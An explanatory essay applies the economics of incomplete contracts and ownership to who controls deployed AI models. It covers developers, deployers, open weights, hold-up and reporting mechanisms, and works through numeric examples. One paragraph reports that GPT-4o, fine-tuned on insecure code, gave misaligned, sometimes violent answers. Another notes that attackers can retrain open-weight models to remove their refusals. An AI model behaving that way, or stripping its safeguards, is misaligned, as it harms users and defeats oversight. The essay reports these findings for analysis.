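# Incomplete contracts and control over deployed AI models

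## Why contracts over AI models leave gaps, and who fills them

An incomplete contract does not settle what the parties must do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. When something happens that the contract does not cover, somebody still has to decide what to do, and it matters a good deal who that is. Economists have built a theory around this problem since the 1980s. The theory applies to contracts over AI models, which tend to have large gaps.

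Suppose a hospital software company licenses a language model for three years and uses it to summarise patients' letters. In the second year, a security researcher connects the same model to a few ordinary programming tools and finds that it can break into hospital networks. The contract covers price, reliability, patient data and forbidden uses, but not dangerous abilities discovered after signing. The model's maker wants to block some of the model's abilities. The software company fears that the block will spoil the summaries, which staff at three hundred hospitals read every morning.

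The model's maker is the developer, the organisation that trains a model and first decides how to release it. The software company is the deployer, which builds the model into a product and offers that product to others. The hospitals are the users. One organisation can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does when its staff use a model it has not released. It matters who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

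If the developer had found the ability before release, it could have acted alone, because the public would have had neither a copy of the model nor a contract to use it. Anthropic was in that position in 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public after the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. OpenAI was in the same position in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, over fears of misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two decisions.

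### Where the gaps come from

In his published Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) illustrates the problem with the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. The plant wants pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the two firms cannot tell in advance which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal costs the mine less to produce but costs the plant more to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The word "safe" causes the same problem in a contract over an AI model as "pure" does in a contract for coal.

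Economists usually give three reasons for such gaps, which Tirole sets out in *Incomplete Contracts* (1999). The parties cannot foresee every event, writing terms for all the events they do foresee would cost too much, and a court can enforce only terms it can understand and check. Tirole calls the usual appeal to these reasons "hand-waving" and argues that parties who can at least foresee what they stand to gain or lose may be able to contract around events they cannot describe. For AI models, though, each of the three reasons has a concrete basis.

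Contracts over AI models leave gaps partly because the parties cannot foresee everything a model will be able to do. Developers learn what a model can do by experimenting with it, and they keep learning after release. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) cites research in which different ways of prompting, steering or further training a model brought out different capabilities. A test result therefore depends on the method used as well as the model, and someone with a better method may later get more out of the same model. Even if its weights stay the same, a model may solve problems it failed to solve during testing once it has new tools or more computing power for each answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that such gains are easier to scale up in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and gives one provider a score of 25% for describing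 how its assessments allow for gains after training.

Further training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security holes, and the altered model then gave misaligned answers, some of them violent, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. A deployer who orders a narrow piece of training is unlikely to think of negotiating a clause to cover such side effects.

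OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The company had just paused limited internal use of a model that works alone for long periods, after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI has an interest in making this claim, because it supports the company's policy of releasing models in stages, but the company is also admitting that its own tests are limited.

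Writing the terms is also expensive. The mine sells one material for one purpose, but a general-purpose model can summarise letters, write code and answer questions about medicines, and the dangers of each task depend on which tools the deployer connects and who the users are. In a made-up example, 40 kinds of task, 25 kinds of tool and 20 kinds of user make 20,000 combinations to consider, even before lawyers draft any remedies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise notes that no data licence can list every later combination with other data.

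Parties sometimes leave gaps in a contract deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect several reasons from the economic literature. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. One party may also know of a possible problem and stay silent because asking for a clause on it would reveal it. A developer that privately doubts how well a model resists misuse has this reason not to raise the subject with a customer.

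The remaining difficulty is verifiability, meaning whether a party can prove a fact to a court. Two companies may both see that a model has become risky but be unable to prove it, because there is no agreed measure of safety. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, has two levels, High and Critical. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's equivalent has numbered AI Safety Levels, and the chipmaker NVIDIA's has scores from MR1 to MR5. These documents cover overlapping but different lists of dangers, and such frameworks seldom quantify the risk itself. A judge who had to decide whether a model was "reasonably safe" would therefore have little to measure it against. The parties could instead name a particular test and a passing score. That clause would be easy to enforce, but it would cover only what the test covers.

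### Who decides when the contract does not

The law fills some of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who earns a fixed sum for every box carried across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the worker walks round it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, knowing that a court, an employer or the neighbours would treat breaking it as a wrong. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. They work well where everyone already knows what decent conduct looks like, which is less true for a language model with a new ability than for a vase. Courts are also slow. A court might rule in two years that the developer owed the hospitals a warning, but someone has to decide this week whether the model should run.

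Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because its only reward is for moving boxes. They apply the theory of incomplete contracts to the relation between a designer and a machine, treating the reward function (the rule that scores the machine's behaviour) as the contract, and argue that gaps in it are routine and largely unavoidable. In a contract between a developer and a deployer, by contrast, the machine is what the parties are contracting over, like the coal mine in Hart's example.

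When neither the contract nor the law settles a matter, whoever holds the residual control rights decides. Hart and the economist Sanford Grossman came to think that owning an asset means holding these rights, so the owner decides how to use it wherever the contract does not specify. If a model runs on the developer's servers and the contract does not cover a newly found hacking ability, the developer decides whether to block it.

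The right matters even if the two sides can renegotiate, because it sets the terms on which they do so. The power plant could offer to pay for cleaner coal, but it was built next to this mine, and hauling coal from another would be expensive. Its location is a relationship-specific investment, meaning money or effort worth more inside one business relationship than outside it. The mine can therefore charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal. Economists call this hold-up, which means using the other side's sunk investment to demand better terms after the fact. A deployer makes a relationship-specific investment when it spends six months fitting its prompts, tests and staff training to a single model, and the developer could then hold it up by doubling the model's price. How much the developer can extract depends on the deployer's outside option, which is what the deployer still has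 if bargaining fails. That might be a rival's model that does the job nearly as well.

Hold-up can also favour the deployer. A deployer who runs the model on its own machines can refuse to install a safety update (a change meant to reduce harm after release) until the developer offers a discount.

A party that expects hold-up may avoid depending on the other side, for instance by building a power plant halfway between several mines. Grossman, Hart and John Moore developed this idea into a formal model of who should own what. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that act for a person inside that person's accounts on a shopping or messaging platform. The user invests in setting up tasks, and the agent's maker invests in fitting it to the platform. If the platform may shut agents out at will, both invest less. If users have a protected right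 to send in an agent, investment recovers, but some of the losses from a security failure fall on the platform or on strangers instead of the agent's maker. These results come from a model with assumed values, not from measurements of any real platform. They still illustrate a general problem for AI, which is that a bargain between two companies can suit both of them and ignore third-party harm, the harm to people who never signed anything.

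Every choice of who holds the right to decide on unforeseen uses has drawbacks. For personal data, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three possible holders. A company with this right will exploit unforeseen uses. If the person described in the data has the right, every new use requires another request for consent. An intermediary acting for that person has interests of its own.

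### Seven rights and four forms of release

Asking who owns an AI model is too coarse a question, though it is usually enough for a coal mine. Tirole describes ownership as a bundle of decision rights, and releasing a model can divide the bundle. At least seven rights are worth separating. Running a model means operating its weights on a computer. Inspecting it means examining the weights and what happens inside them, rather than reading its answers. Modifying it means changing the weights by further training, while updating it means replacing the version, filters or instructions in service. Restricting use means refusing certain requests or customers, and monitoring use means seeing what people do with the model. Withdrawing a model means ending its use.

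Developers release models in four main ways. Under API access, customers use the model over a network while the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. Managed fine-tuning keeps this arrangement but adds further training for a particular customer. A customer-run model goes to one customer, who runs it on systems the developer cannot reach. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The table gives the usual position for each, which a particular contract can change.

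| Right | API access | Managed fine-tuning | Customer-run model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Developer, at the deployer's request | Developer, at the deployer's request | Deployer | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Inspect | Developer | Developer; the deployer knows its own training data | Deployer, unless contract or encryption prevents it | Anyone with a copy |
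| Modify | Developer | Shared: the deployer picks the data, the developer sets the method and limits | Deployer in practice; the licence may forbid it | Anyone with a copy, within the licence |
| Update | Developer; the deployer may be able to keep an old version for a time | Developer for the base model and filters; the deployer for retraining its own version | Developer supplies, deployer installs | Developer publishes, each holder chooses |
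| Restrict use | Developer for all customers; deployer for its own users | Developer for all customers; deployer for its own users | Developer by contract only; deployer in practice | Developer by licence only; each holder in practice |
| Monitor | Developer, within contract and privacy law; deployer for its own product | Developer, within contract and privacy law; deployer for its own product | Deployer; the developer learns what the deployer reports | Each holder, for its own copy |
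| Withdraw | Developer | Developer | Deployer; the developer can end the licence and stop supply | Each holder, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call a right on paper formal authority and the power to use it real authority. Under API access, the developer has both. Futurism reported that Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 with new safeguards in June 2026, then quickly adjusted its policy after AI researchers complained that the safeguards had crippled the model. The complaints evidently had some influence, but Anthropic made both decisions, and no customer had to install anything.

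OpenAI's usage policy for its open-weight gpt-oss models gives it grounds for objecting to misuse but no means of stopping it. The models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits use, modification and redistribution, including for profit, and holders run them on their own or rented machines. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that after release, a determined attacker could retrain the models to get round their refusals, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. It adds that some deployers will have to rebuild the safeguards that OpenAI's own service provides.

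Hart notes that buying the mine would be worth little if only its present manager could run it, since the manager could then demand a huge pay rise for mining cleaner coal. Similarly, a deployer that runs a model itself may hold the weights and have every right to modify them, but lack the people who could remove a hacking ability without making the model worse at summarizing. It would have real authority to switch the model off, but would need the developer for any more precise change.

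Under API access, the developer in the hospital case could block the ability that afternoon, leaving the software company to protest, sue or find another model. Under managed fine-tuning, the developer could do the same, though somebody would have to check whether the company's fine-tuned version still worked with the block in place. If the company ran the model itself, the developer would have to persuade it to act. If the company had downloaded open weights, the developer might not know that it was using the model.

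## How ownership changes what each party invests

Long before anyone found the hacking ability, the hospital software company had spent money fitting its product to the model, and the developer had spent money teaching the model the abbreviations doctors use. Both companies knew that something unforeseen would probably come up, and both knew which of them would decide what to do about it. Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that control matters because how much each side invests at the start depends on who it expects to have control later, even if every dispute ends in a sensible deal.

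### The order of events

The theory has two dates. On the first, two parties sign a contract that settles only who owns each asset and what one party pays the other at the outset. Each then decides alone how much to invest in the relationship. By the second date, it is clear which of the many possible decisions needs to be made. The owner may decide as it likes, but the other party can offer money for a different decision. They strike a bargain, carry it out and collect the proceeds.

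Grossman and Hart illustrate this with a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells better than expected, and the contract doesn't cover a second print run, so the owner of the press decides whether to print more. If a second run is worth having, the two will agree to it regardless of who owns the press, but a printer who owns it can refuse and so gets a larger share of the profit.

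This theory of ownership works only if a contract cannot fix the investments, the later decision or the benefits each side receives. If the parties could write down the later decision in advance, each would know what it was investing for and would invest the right amount under any owner. If they could write down the investments, a penalty clause would enforce them. If they could sign over the benefits, one company could take them all and no conflict would remain. Grossman and Hart admit that ruling out all three completely is "very strong", and treat it as a first step.

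Partial versions of the assumption are easier to believe. In the coal example, Hart notes that a contract could require the power plant to build next to the mine, but might not ensure that it installs a boiler suited to that mine's coal. Similarly, a court could check whether the software company paid for forty days of staff training, but could hardly check whether the engineers wrote the prompts with care.

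The theory also assumes that the parties can estimate what control will be worth to them but cannot describe the decisions it will cover. Critics such as Tirole find this combination suspicious. Grossman and Hart reply that a manager can have a fair idea of what a typical special request will be worth even if a contract listing every possible request would cost too much to write.

### Why both sides invest too little

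An example with invented figures shows the mechanism. The developer does an amount of work i to adapt its model to the deployer's needs, and the deployer does an amount d to build the model into its product. Their costs are i²/2 and d²/2 respectively, so each extra unit of work costs more than the last. If they cooperate at the second date, the joint value is Ai + Bd, where A = 10 is the value of each unit of the developer's work and B = 6 is the value of each unit of the deployer's.

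The joint surplus is largest when each side invests until the next unit costs as much as it adds to the joint value. Then i = 10 and d = 6, the joint value is 136 and the costs total 68, which leaves a surplus of 68.

Now suppose that the developer controls the model. If talks fail, it can still use the model elsewhere and keeps 60% of the value of its own work, or 6i. The deployer's prompts are useless without the model, so it keeps nothing. A deal raises the total from 6i to 10i + 6d, a gain of 4i + 6d, which the two sides split equally:

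- Developer's receipts: 6i + ½(4i + 6d) = 8i + 3d
- Deployer's receipts: ½(4i + 6d) = 2i + 3d

The developer receives 8 for each unit of work worth 10, so it stops at i = 8. The deployer receives 3 for each unit worth 6, so it stops at d = 3. The joint value is now 98 and the costs are 36.5, leaving a surplus of 61.5. The talks succeed and the model goes to its best use, but the two companies still lose 6.5 because each stopped working too early.

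In the general version, the equal split leads each party to put half its weight on what its investment would earn without a deal and half on what it would earn with one. If B is a party's benefit net of its costs and a is its investment, the party chooses a so that

½ ∂B/∂a (no deal) + ½ ∂B/∂a (deal) = 0.

The best plan would put all the weight on the second term, so the possibility of a breakdown distorts what the parties do even if the talks never break down. In the example, a party that would keep a fraction f of the value of its own work after a breakdown receives a share s = ½(1 + f) of that value when the talks succeed. It then does s times the best amount of work. The resulting loss is A²(1 − s)²/2 for the developer's work and B²(1 − s)²/2 for the deployer's. The developer's share of 80% reduces the surplus by 2, and the deployer's share of 50% reduces it by 4.5.

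The next table adds two arrangements. Under deployer control, if talks fail, the deployer keeps 60% of the value of its own work and the developer keeps nothing. If each party can veto any use of the model, neither keeps anything when talks fail.

| Arrangement | Developer's work | Deployer's work | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 6 | 68 |
| Developer control | 8 | 3 | 61.5 |
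| Deployer control | 5 | 4.8 | 54.78 |
| Each can veto | 5 | 3 | 51 |

Both sides usually underinvest, but in Grossman and Hart's 1986 theory an owner may invest too much while the other party invests too little. This happens when control would let the owner arrange things so much in its own favor that its work would earn more without a deal than with one. If the developer could get 110% of the cooperative value of its work by setting the update schedule purely for its own convenience, it would choose i = 10.5, above the best level. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) rules this out by assuming that a person's extra work is never worth less when more people and assets join in. Under that assumption, each party invests either too little or the right amount.

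### Giving control to the side whose work matters more

Moving control from the deployer to the developer raises the developer's share of the value of its own work from 50% to 80% and lowers the deployer's from 80% to 50%. The developer's stronger incentives add 10.5 to the surplus, while the deployer's weaker incentives reduce it by 3.78. The developer should have control in this example because its work is worth more per unit. If we swap the values of A and B, so that the deployer's work is worth 10 per unit and the developer's 6, deployer control yields a surplus of 61.5 and developer control yields 54.78.

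The deployer would still rather have control. After costs, and before any payment at signing, the deployer gets 36.52 with control and 20.5 without it, while the developer gets 41 with control and 18.26 without it. The developer therefore gains 22.74 from control, more than the 16.02 the deployer loses, and both would be better off if the developer took control and paid the deployer 19 at signing. Hart and Moore assume that such bargaining at the outset puts control where it creates the most value, but this requires the buyer to have cash. With A and B reversed, the deployer ought to buy control from the developer, and a start-up deployer may not have the money.

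Only work that a change of control would affect counts here. A developer may have spent a billion dollars training a model before this customer came along, but changing who controls the model now would not affect that spending. The figure A measures the value of what the developer might still do for the deployer, such as adapting the model, testing it on medical letters or preparing better versions.

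The parties can also divide the control rights. Grossman and Hart show that if each side cares mainly about decisions over its own assets, letting each control its own assets is close to the best arrangement. If a decision hardly affects one side, the other should make it. For example, the deployer might choose the layout of the summaries while the developer chooses how to schedule work on its servers. Who controls a decision doesn't affect investment if the decision changes only the level of a party's income and not the return on its extra work. A one-off fee of $50,000 for moving to new servers would reduce the software company's income, but once the company had decided to stay with the developer, the fee would give it no reason to write worse prompts.

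Grossman and Hart apply their theory to American insurance, where the asset is a list of clients. An agent who works to find loyal customers is rewarded with commissions when they renew. If the insurer owns the list, it can raise prices or let its service decline, and the agent loses those commissions when the customers leave. An agent who owns the list can move the customers to another insurer. Agents should therefore own the list where renewals depend heavily on their work. In the 1970s and 1980s, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance but only about 12% for life insurance, where policies run longer and customers switch less.

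These figures fit the theory but don't prove it. The economist Howard Marvel had attributed similar differences to insurers' wish to protect their spending on advertising, and Grossman and Hart argued that their account fitted more of the facts. The case is still useful for AI because a client list is information, which anyone can copy. Owning the list is valuable only because the law or a contract stops the other side from using it.

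### Complementary assets and joint vetoes

Hart and Moore define ownership solely as the power to exclude others from an asset, and they extend the theory to any number of people and assets. They divide the gains using the Shapley value, which gives each person the average amount that person would add if everyone joined the group in random order. With two people, this splits the gain equally.

The main illustration is a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich passenger and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the passenger. The chef then expects only a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than the 100 spent, and so does not learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef does not need this skipper, because others are available. The chef then expects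 half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. The passenger should own the yacht in this case, despite making no investment, because the chef's skill is worthless without the passenger.

Hart and Moore conclude that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. If the software company can get nothing out of the weights without the developer's engineers, giving the company control adds nothing to its fallback. The deployer's fraction f then drops from 60% to zero, and surplus under deployer control falls from 54.78 to 51. When only one party has an investment to make, that party should own everything.

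Assets that are useless apart should have the same owner. Suppose that the chef owned the yacht's galley, the skipper owned its hull, and each of the three people could now do something worth 240 to customers in general. The chef and the skipper would each need the other's agreement, so each would receive half the value of their own work. The passenger would need agreement from both and would receive a third. If the chef owned the hull as well, the chef would receive the full value, the passenger would receive half, and the skipper would still receive half, so nobody would have less incentive to invest. Encrypted weights and the key that unlocks them are also useless apart. If the deployer stores the encrypted file and the developer keeps the only key, neither can run that copy alone.

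A split of this kind amounts to a joint veto, and Hart and Moore prove that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset. In the example, the deployer already receives half the value of its own work under developer control. Giving it a veto doesn't change that share, because it still can't use the model without a deal. But now the developer can't either, so the developer's share drops from 80% to 50%. The surplus falls from 61.5 to 51, and the deployer does no more work than before. Whatever its effect on safety, a clause that requires both companies to agree before anyone may use the model therefore weakens one side's incentive to invest without strengthening the other's.

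### When each side has a copy

A coal mine, a printing press and a yacht are rival assets, so one person's use interferes with another's. Grossman and Hart stress that when one party buys control of an asset, the other loses it. Model weights are different because the deployer can receive a complete copy while the developer keeps its own.

Suppose each side has a copy and keeps 60% of the value of its own work if talks fail. Both then receive an 80% share, so the developer chooses i = 8 and the deployer d = 4.8. The surplus is 65.28, which is higher than when either side has sole control. The argument for a single owner therefore depends on the asset being rival.

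Some economists would doubt that a better fallback always improves behaviour. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) cite later extensions of the theory in which a party invests better after losing an asset, for instance because it then has less reason to seek a bigger share of existing gains. A deployer with its own copy might spend months learning to run the model without the developer, mainly to make its threat to leave more convincing. The figure of 65.28 does not account for this kind of wasted effort.

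A more serious problem is that training changes the asset itself, the model's weights. Hart and Moore assume that an investment makes the investor more productive, not the asset. If the chef leaves the yacht, the chef's skills leave too. But when a developer trains a model to read medical abbreviations, that ability is in the weights, and a deployer with a copy keeps it after the developer leaves.

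To allow for this, let g be the fraction of the value of the developer's work that the deployer keeps after a breakdown. The developer's share becomes s = ½(1 + f − g). Suppose the deployer keeps 80% (g = 0.8), losing only later fixes and advice, and the developer keeps only 10% (f = 0.1), because the deployer can pass copies on to customers who would otherwise have paid the developer. Then s = ½(1 + 0.1 − 0.8) = 0.15, and the developer does 15% of the best amount of work. The deployer still chooses 4.8, and total surplus falls to about 31.2.

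The developer's weaker fallback accounts for the smaller part of this drop. If f fell from 60% to 10% and the deployer could keep none of the developer's work, the developer would choose i = 5.5 instead of 8. Because the deployer can keep 80% of the value, the developer chooses only 1.5. If more of the developer's contribution were continuing service, and the deployer could keep only 30%, the developer would choose i = 4 and the surplus would recover to 49.28. It is therefore important to measure how much of a model's value lies in the file and how much in the later service, which can't be done with invented figures.

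The ranking of the arrangements also changes. A joint veto, which gave the worst result in the table, still yields 51 because neither side can leave and take the other's work, and it is now much better than two copies. Hart and Moore anticipated this in a footnote about two people who build an asset together to sell. If one of them owns it and takes all the proceeds, the other has no reason to work, so joint ownership may be better. Their rule against joint vetoes is therefore not a safe guide for weights. Developer control still gives a surplus of 61.5, provided the deployer has no copy and the deployer's work does not end up in the developer's copy. If the deployer had the only copy and kept 80% of the value of the developer's work, the surplus would be 26.78, about half the figure in the table for deployer control.

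A deployer can lose the benefit of its work in the same way when that work goes into the model's weights. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies the theory to a head office and its local managers. A café manager should own the café while her knowledge of the neighbourhood's tastes stays in her head, because she then benefits from learning even if she falls out with head office. AI can move much of this knowledge into databases and weights, which head office can copy at almost no cost. Control by head office then becomes more attractive, especially where branches need coordination, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may weaken people's incentives to acquire knowledge. The software company would be in the café manager's position if its staff corrected thousands of summaries and the developer trained its own model on the corrections.

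### Outsiders, many customers and posted terms

The surplus in these calculations counts only what the two companies gain. It would still be 61.5 if criminals used the model to shut down a hospital that had no contract with either company, so the theory can't by itself show who should control a dangerous model. Hart and Moore even prove that people with no economic connection to the parties should have no control rights, at least if the parties can assign control by lottery when neither should have it outright. But their proof assumes that the parties' decisions don't harm outsiders.

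The example also has only one deployer, while a popular model has thousands. Hart and Moore consider a pipeline that serves many oil refineries and never runs short of capacity, which roughly resembles a model on a network. If only the refineries' investments matter, they should share control of the pipeline, for instance by voting. But with 301 equal refineries, one vote each and majority rule, each would receive only about 50.2% of the value of its extra work, compared with 50% if somebody else owned the pipeline. In a related case, one party's work matters about as much as that of all the small parties together. Hart and Moore conclude that this party should have all the control, since the others would gain so little from sharing it. A developer with hundreds of small customers may therefore have a stronger claim to control than the one-deployer example suggests. The calculation assumes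 that each customer is replaceable and that one customer's use doesn't interfere with another's.

Small customers seldom bargain. They accept the developer's posted terms or go elsewhere. Grossman and Hart expect their results to hold for many ways of dividing the gain besides an equal split, but posted terms can overturn the ranking in the example. Suppose the developer sets its terms after both sides have invested, and leaves the deployer with only what it would have if it walked away. Under developer control, the deployer would have nothing, so it does no work, the developer does the best amount (10), and the surplus is 50. Under deployer control, the developer must offer at least the 60% that the deployer could keep on its own. The deployer then chooses d = 3.6, the developer still chooses 10, and the surplus is 65.12. When one side can dictate the price, the surplus is larger if the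 other side has control.

The timing of the offer matters too. If the developer fixed its price in advance for the whole term, the deployer would keep all the value of its extra work, but the developer would earn nothing more from that customer by improving the model. In a case Hart (2011) studies, a seller's investment affects what the buyer gets, and letting the seller make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can produce the best result, as long as the two sides do not renegotiate and a buyer who feels cheated does not retaliate by cooperating less. If the buyer might retaliate this way, the best contract limits what the seller may offer.

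## Whether better contracts could close the gaps

In the calculations above, each company stops working too early because no contract can tie its pay to the value of its work, which both can see but neither can prove to a court. If a contract could get them to report honestly what they both know, the deployer could pay the developer according to the quality of the model, and it would matter far less which of them controlled it. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that rational parties could write such a contract even if they could not describe in advance the events it would have to cover.

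### Getting the parties to report what they know

Maskin and Tirole argue against the ownership theory using one of its own assumptions, that the parties can estimate what they might gain or lose. If they can, they can write the contract in those terms and fill in the physical details later. In the simplest example, a buyer will need one particular good, worth a known sum v, but neither party can say at signing which good it will be. The contract lets the seller describe a good later, and the buyer either accepts it and pays v or rejects it and pays nothing, so the seller will offer the right good.

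Often the value is uncertain too, which gives the buyer a reason to understate it. Moore and Repullo (1988) had already worked out procedures that discourage this by letting one party challenge the other's report. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the idea with a small example that comes from Hart and Moore. Say that the good is an exclusive licence to a model adapted for medical letters, worth either 14 or 10. Both companies know which, but a court does not, and they want the price to equal the value. Their contract sets out three steps:

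1. The deployer reports a high or a low value. If it reports a high value, it pays 14 and the procedure ends.
2. If the deployer reports a low value, the developer may accept the report, in which case the deployer pays 10, or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the deployer pays a fine of 9 to an outsider and may buy the licence for 6. If it buys, the developer collects the fine as well as the 6. If it refuses, the developer also pays the outsider 9, and a coin toss decides which company gets the licence.

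Suppose the true value is 14 and the deployer reports a low value. Once the developer challenges, the deployer loses the fine whatever it does next. It then buys, because buying gives it 8 (14 − 6) and the coin toss gives it an average of 7. The developer therefore gets 15 by challenging and only 10 by not challenging. The deployer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 if it lies, compared with 0 if it tells the truth.

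If the true value is 10, the deployer would get 4 from buying and 5 from the coin toss, so it would refuse to buy. Assuming the licence is worth the same to either company, a developer that challenged an honest report would end up with 5 minus the fine, or −4, so it accepts the report. The deployer tells the truth, nobody pays a fine, and the price matches the value.

Hart shows how a scheme of this kind could replace ownership of the coal mine. A manager who owns the mine has a reason to cut costs, because cheaper coal earns her more from other buyers. Her outside option is p̄ − λc, where c is the cost of supplying the power plant, λ is the share of any saving that she could get elsewhere, and p̄ is a constant. The power plant could instead promise her p̄ + (1 − λ)c, where c is the cost she reports, and keep a right to challenge the report. After paying the mining cost c, she has p̄ − λc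 left, as before, so she has the same reason to cut costs whoever owns the mine.

The general theorem in Maskin and Tirole requires the parties to agree on the odds of different gains and losses, to know what has happened by the time they report, and to stick to the contract. A court must also be able to tell whether a proposed action is feasible. The process need not involve much paperwork, since one party can propose a single action and the other can accept it without starting the challenge procedure.

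The theorem can fail when useful evidence does not affect anyone's gains. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks. A contract could tie his pay to the colour. But if the parties did not foresee the colours, no reporting scheme can recover the information later, because neither party gains or loses by the colour of a finished widget. A developer's internal test records may be evidence of this kind. They could show how carefully it checked a model, but a contract could use them only if it named them in advance.

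Because a reporting scheme draws out only what the parties themselves stand to gain or lose, it also leaves out harm to outsiders.

### Renegotiation and small doubts

The scheme relies on penalties that the two companies would rather not carry out. In the example, a false challenge costs them a combined 18, all paid to an outsider. Both could gain by tearing up the contract and settling privately before paying, and a developer that expects this has less to fear from challenging an honest report. Hart recounts that he and Moore showed in 1999, as did the economist Ilya Segal, that ownership regains its role if the parties can always renegotiate, are indifferent to risk, and cannot use an outsider to collect fines. Without an outsider, whatever one company loses the other gains, so it is hard to punish both.

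Maskin and Tirole reply that fully rational parties could find a way to commit not to renegotiate. Even if they can't, the result still holds if the parties are slightly averse to risk, because a lottery can then replace the outsider. The lottery can hurt a party that dislikes risk without enriching the other. Hart concedes that the three conditions are strong and says he is not very comfortable with them.

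Aghion and colleagues found a different weakness: the scheme assumes that both companies know the value for certain. Suppose instead that each relies on its own evidence, which is wrong about once in 100 cases for the developer and about once in 10,000 for the deployer. If the deployer always told the truth, a developer that had seen signs of a high value and then received a report of a low one would conclude that its own evidence was wrong. If both values were equally likely at the outset, it would put the chance of a high value at about 0.5% and would not challenge the report. The deployer could then safely report a low value every time and save 4.

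Honest reporting therefore fails, and Aghion and colleagues prove that this remains true even as the doubts approach zero. With a different pattern of errors, the companies can also settle into always having the deployer report a low value and the developer leave it unchallenged. When only one side learns the value, a contract alone cannot bring investment close to the best level, but giving the seller an outside option, such as an asset of its own, can.

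*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England staff paper, answers by considering a narrower range of doubts, on the grounds that each party typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does. That assumption is plausible for a deployer judging what a model is worth to its hospitals, but less so where the model's worth depends on hidden faults that the developer understands better.

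### Tests with students

Hart knew of no real contract that used such a scheme when he gave his lecture, 17 years after Maskin and Tirole published theirs. He doubts that judges' unwillingness to enforce the schemes explains this, because he thinks judges would have become willing by now if the schemes were any good. The direct evidence on the schemes comes from laboratory experiments.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, had 348 students in Melbourne play buyers and sellers. A computer gave each buyer a container worth 70 or 20, and the buyer and seller each learned the colour of a ball drawn from it. In the version with perfect information, the container worth 70 held only red balls and the other only blue. The buyer reported a value and paid half of it unless the seller challenged the report.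 After a challenge, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and received a new offer, priced so that only a buyer who had lied should accept it. Each student played ten rounds with perfect information and ten with imperfect information.

The challenges worked much as intended. Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of honest reports, and buyers who had lied accepted the new offer more than 90% of the time. Yet buyers with a valuable container still lied in over 30% of cases, apparently because many feared a challenge even if they told the truth. An honest report of a high value earned 35 if the seller accepted it and lost 25 if the seller challenged it, while a lie earned 20 after a challenge. A buyer who thought an honest report had more than a one in four chance of being challenged would therefore expect to earn more by lying, even if the seller was certain to challenge the lie.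 In an extra treatment that measured these beliefs more carefully, most of the honest buyers also expected to earn more by lying, so the scheme was not the reason many of them told the truth.

Buyers lied more often when the colour of a ball was an imperfect signal of value. When one or two of the 20 balls in each container had the wrong colour, the proportion of buyers who reported a low value after seeing a red ball rose by 15 to 25 percentage points, and it did not fall as buyers gained experience. Signals that were 99% accurate led to as many lies as signals that were 95% accurate.

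Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a scheme in which the seller first chose how much effort to put into the good, as a developer does when it adapts a model. Buyers typically understated the good's value slightly. When challenged, they would have earned more by accepting the new offer, but they refused it 80% of the time, which cost the seller a fine and ended the trade. Buyers who had shown a strong tendency to return unkindness in a questionnaire two weeks earlier told more of these small lies. A smaller fine did not help much, as buyers then told the truth only 34.5% of the time, and pairs who could drop the scheme kept it in 36% of cases.

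The same researchers later designed a new scheme that took retaliation into account, and it achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*). The earlier failures therefore count against particular schemes more than against the whole idea. Companies with lawyers and large contracts may also behave differently from students who earned about 50 Australian dollars each, though their managers may resent a fine just as much.

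### Losses from haggling

Hart concluded from the absence of these schemes that people are not fully rational. He and Moore later developed a theory in which the contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. A party that feels cheated does no more than the contract demands, a response they call shading.

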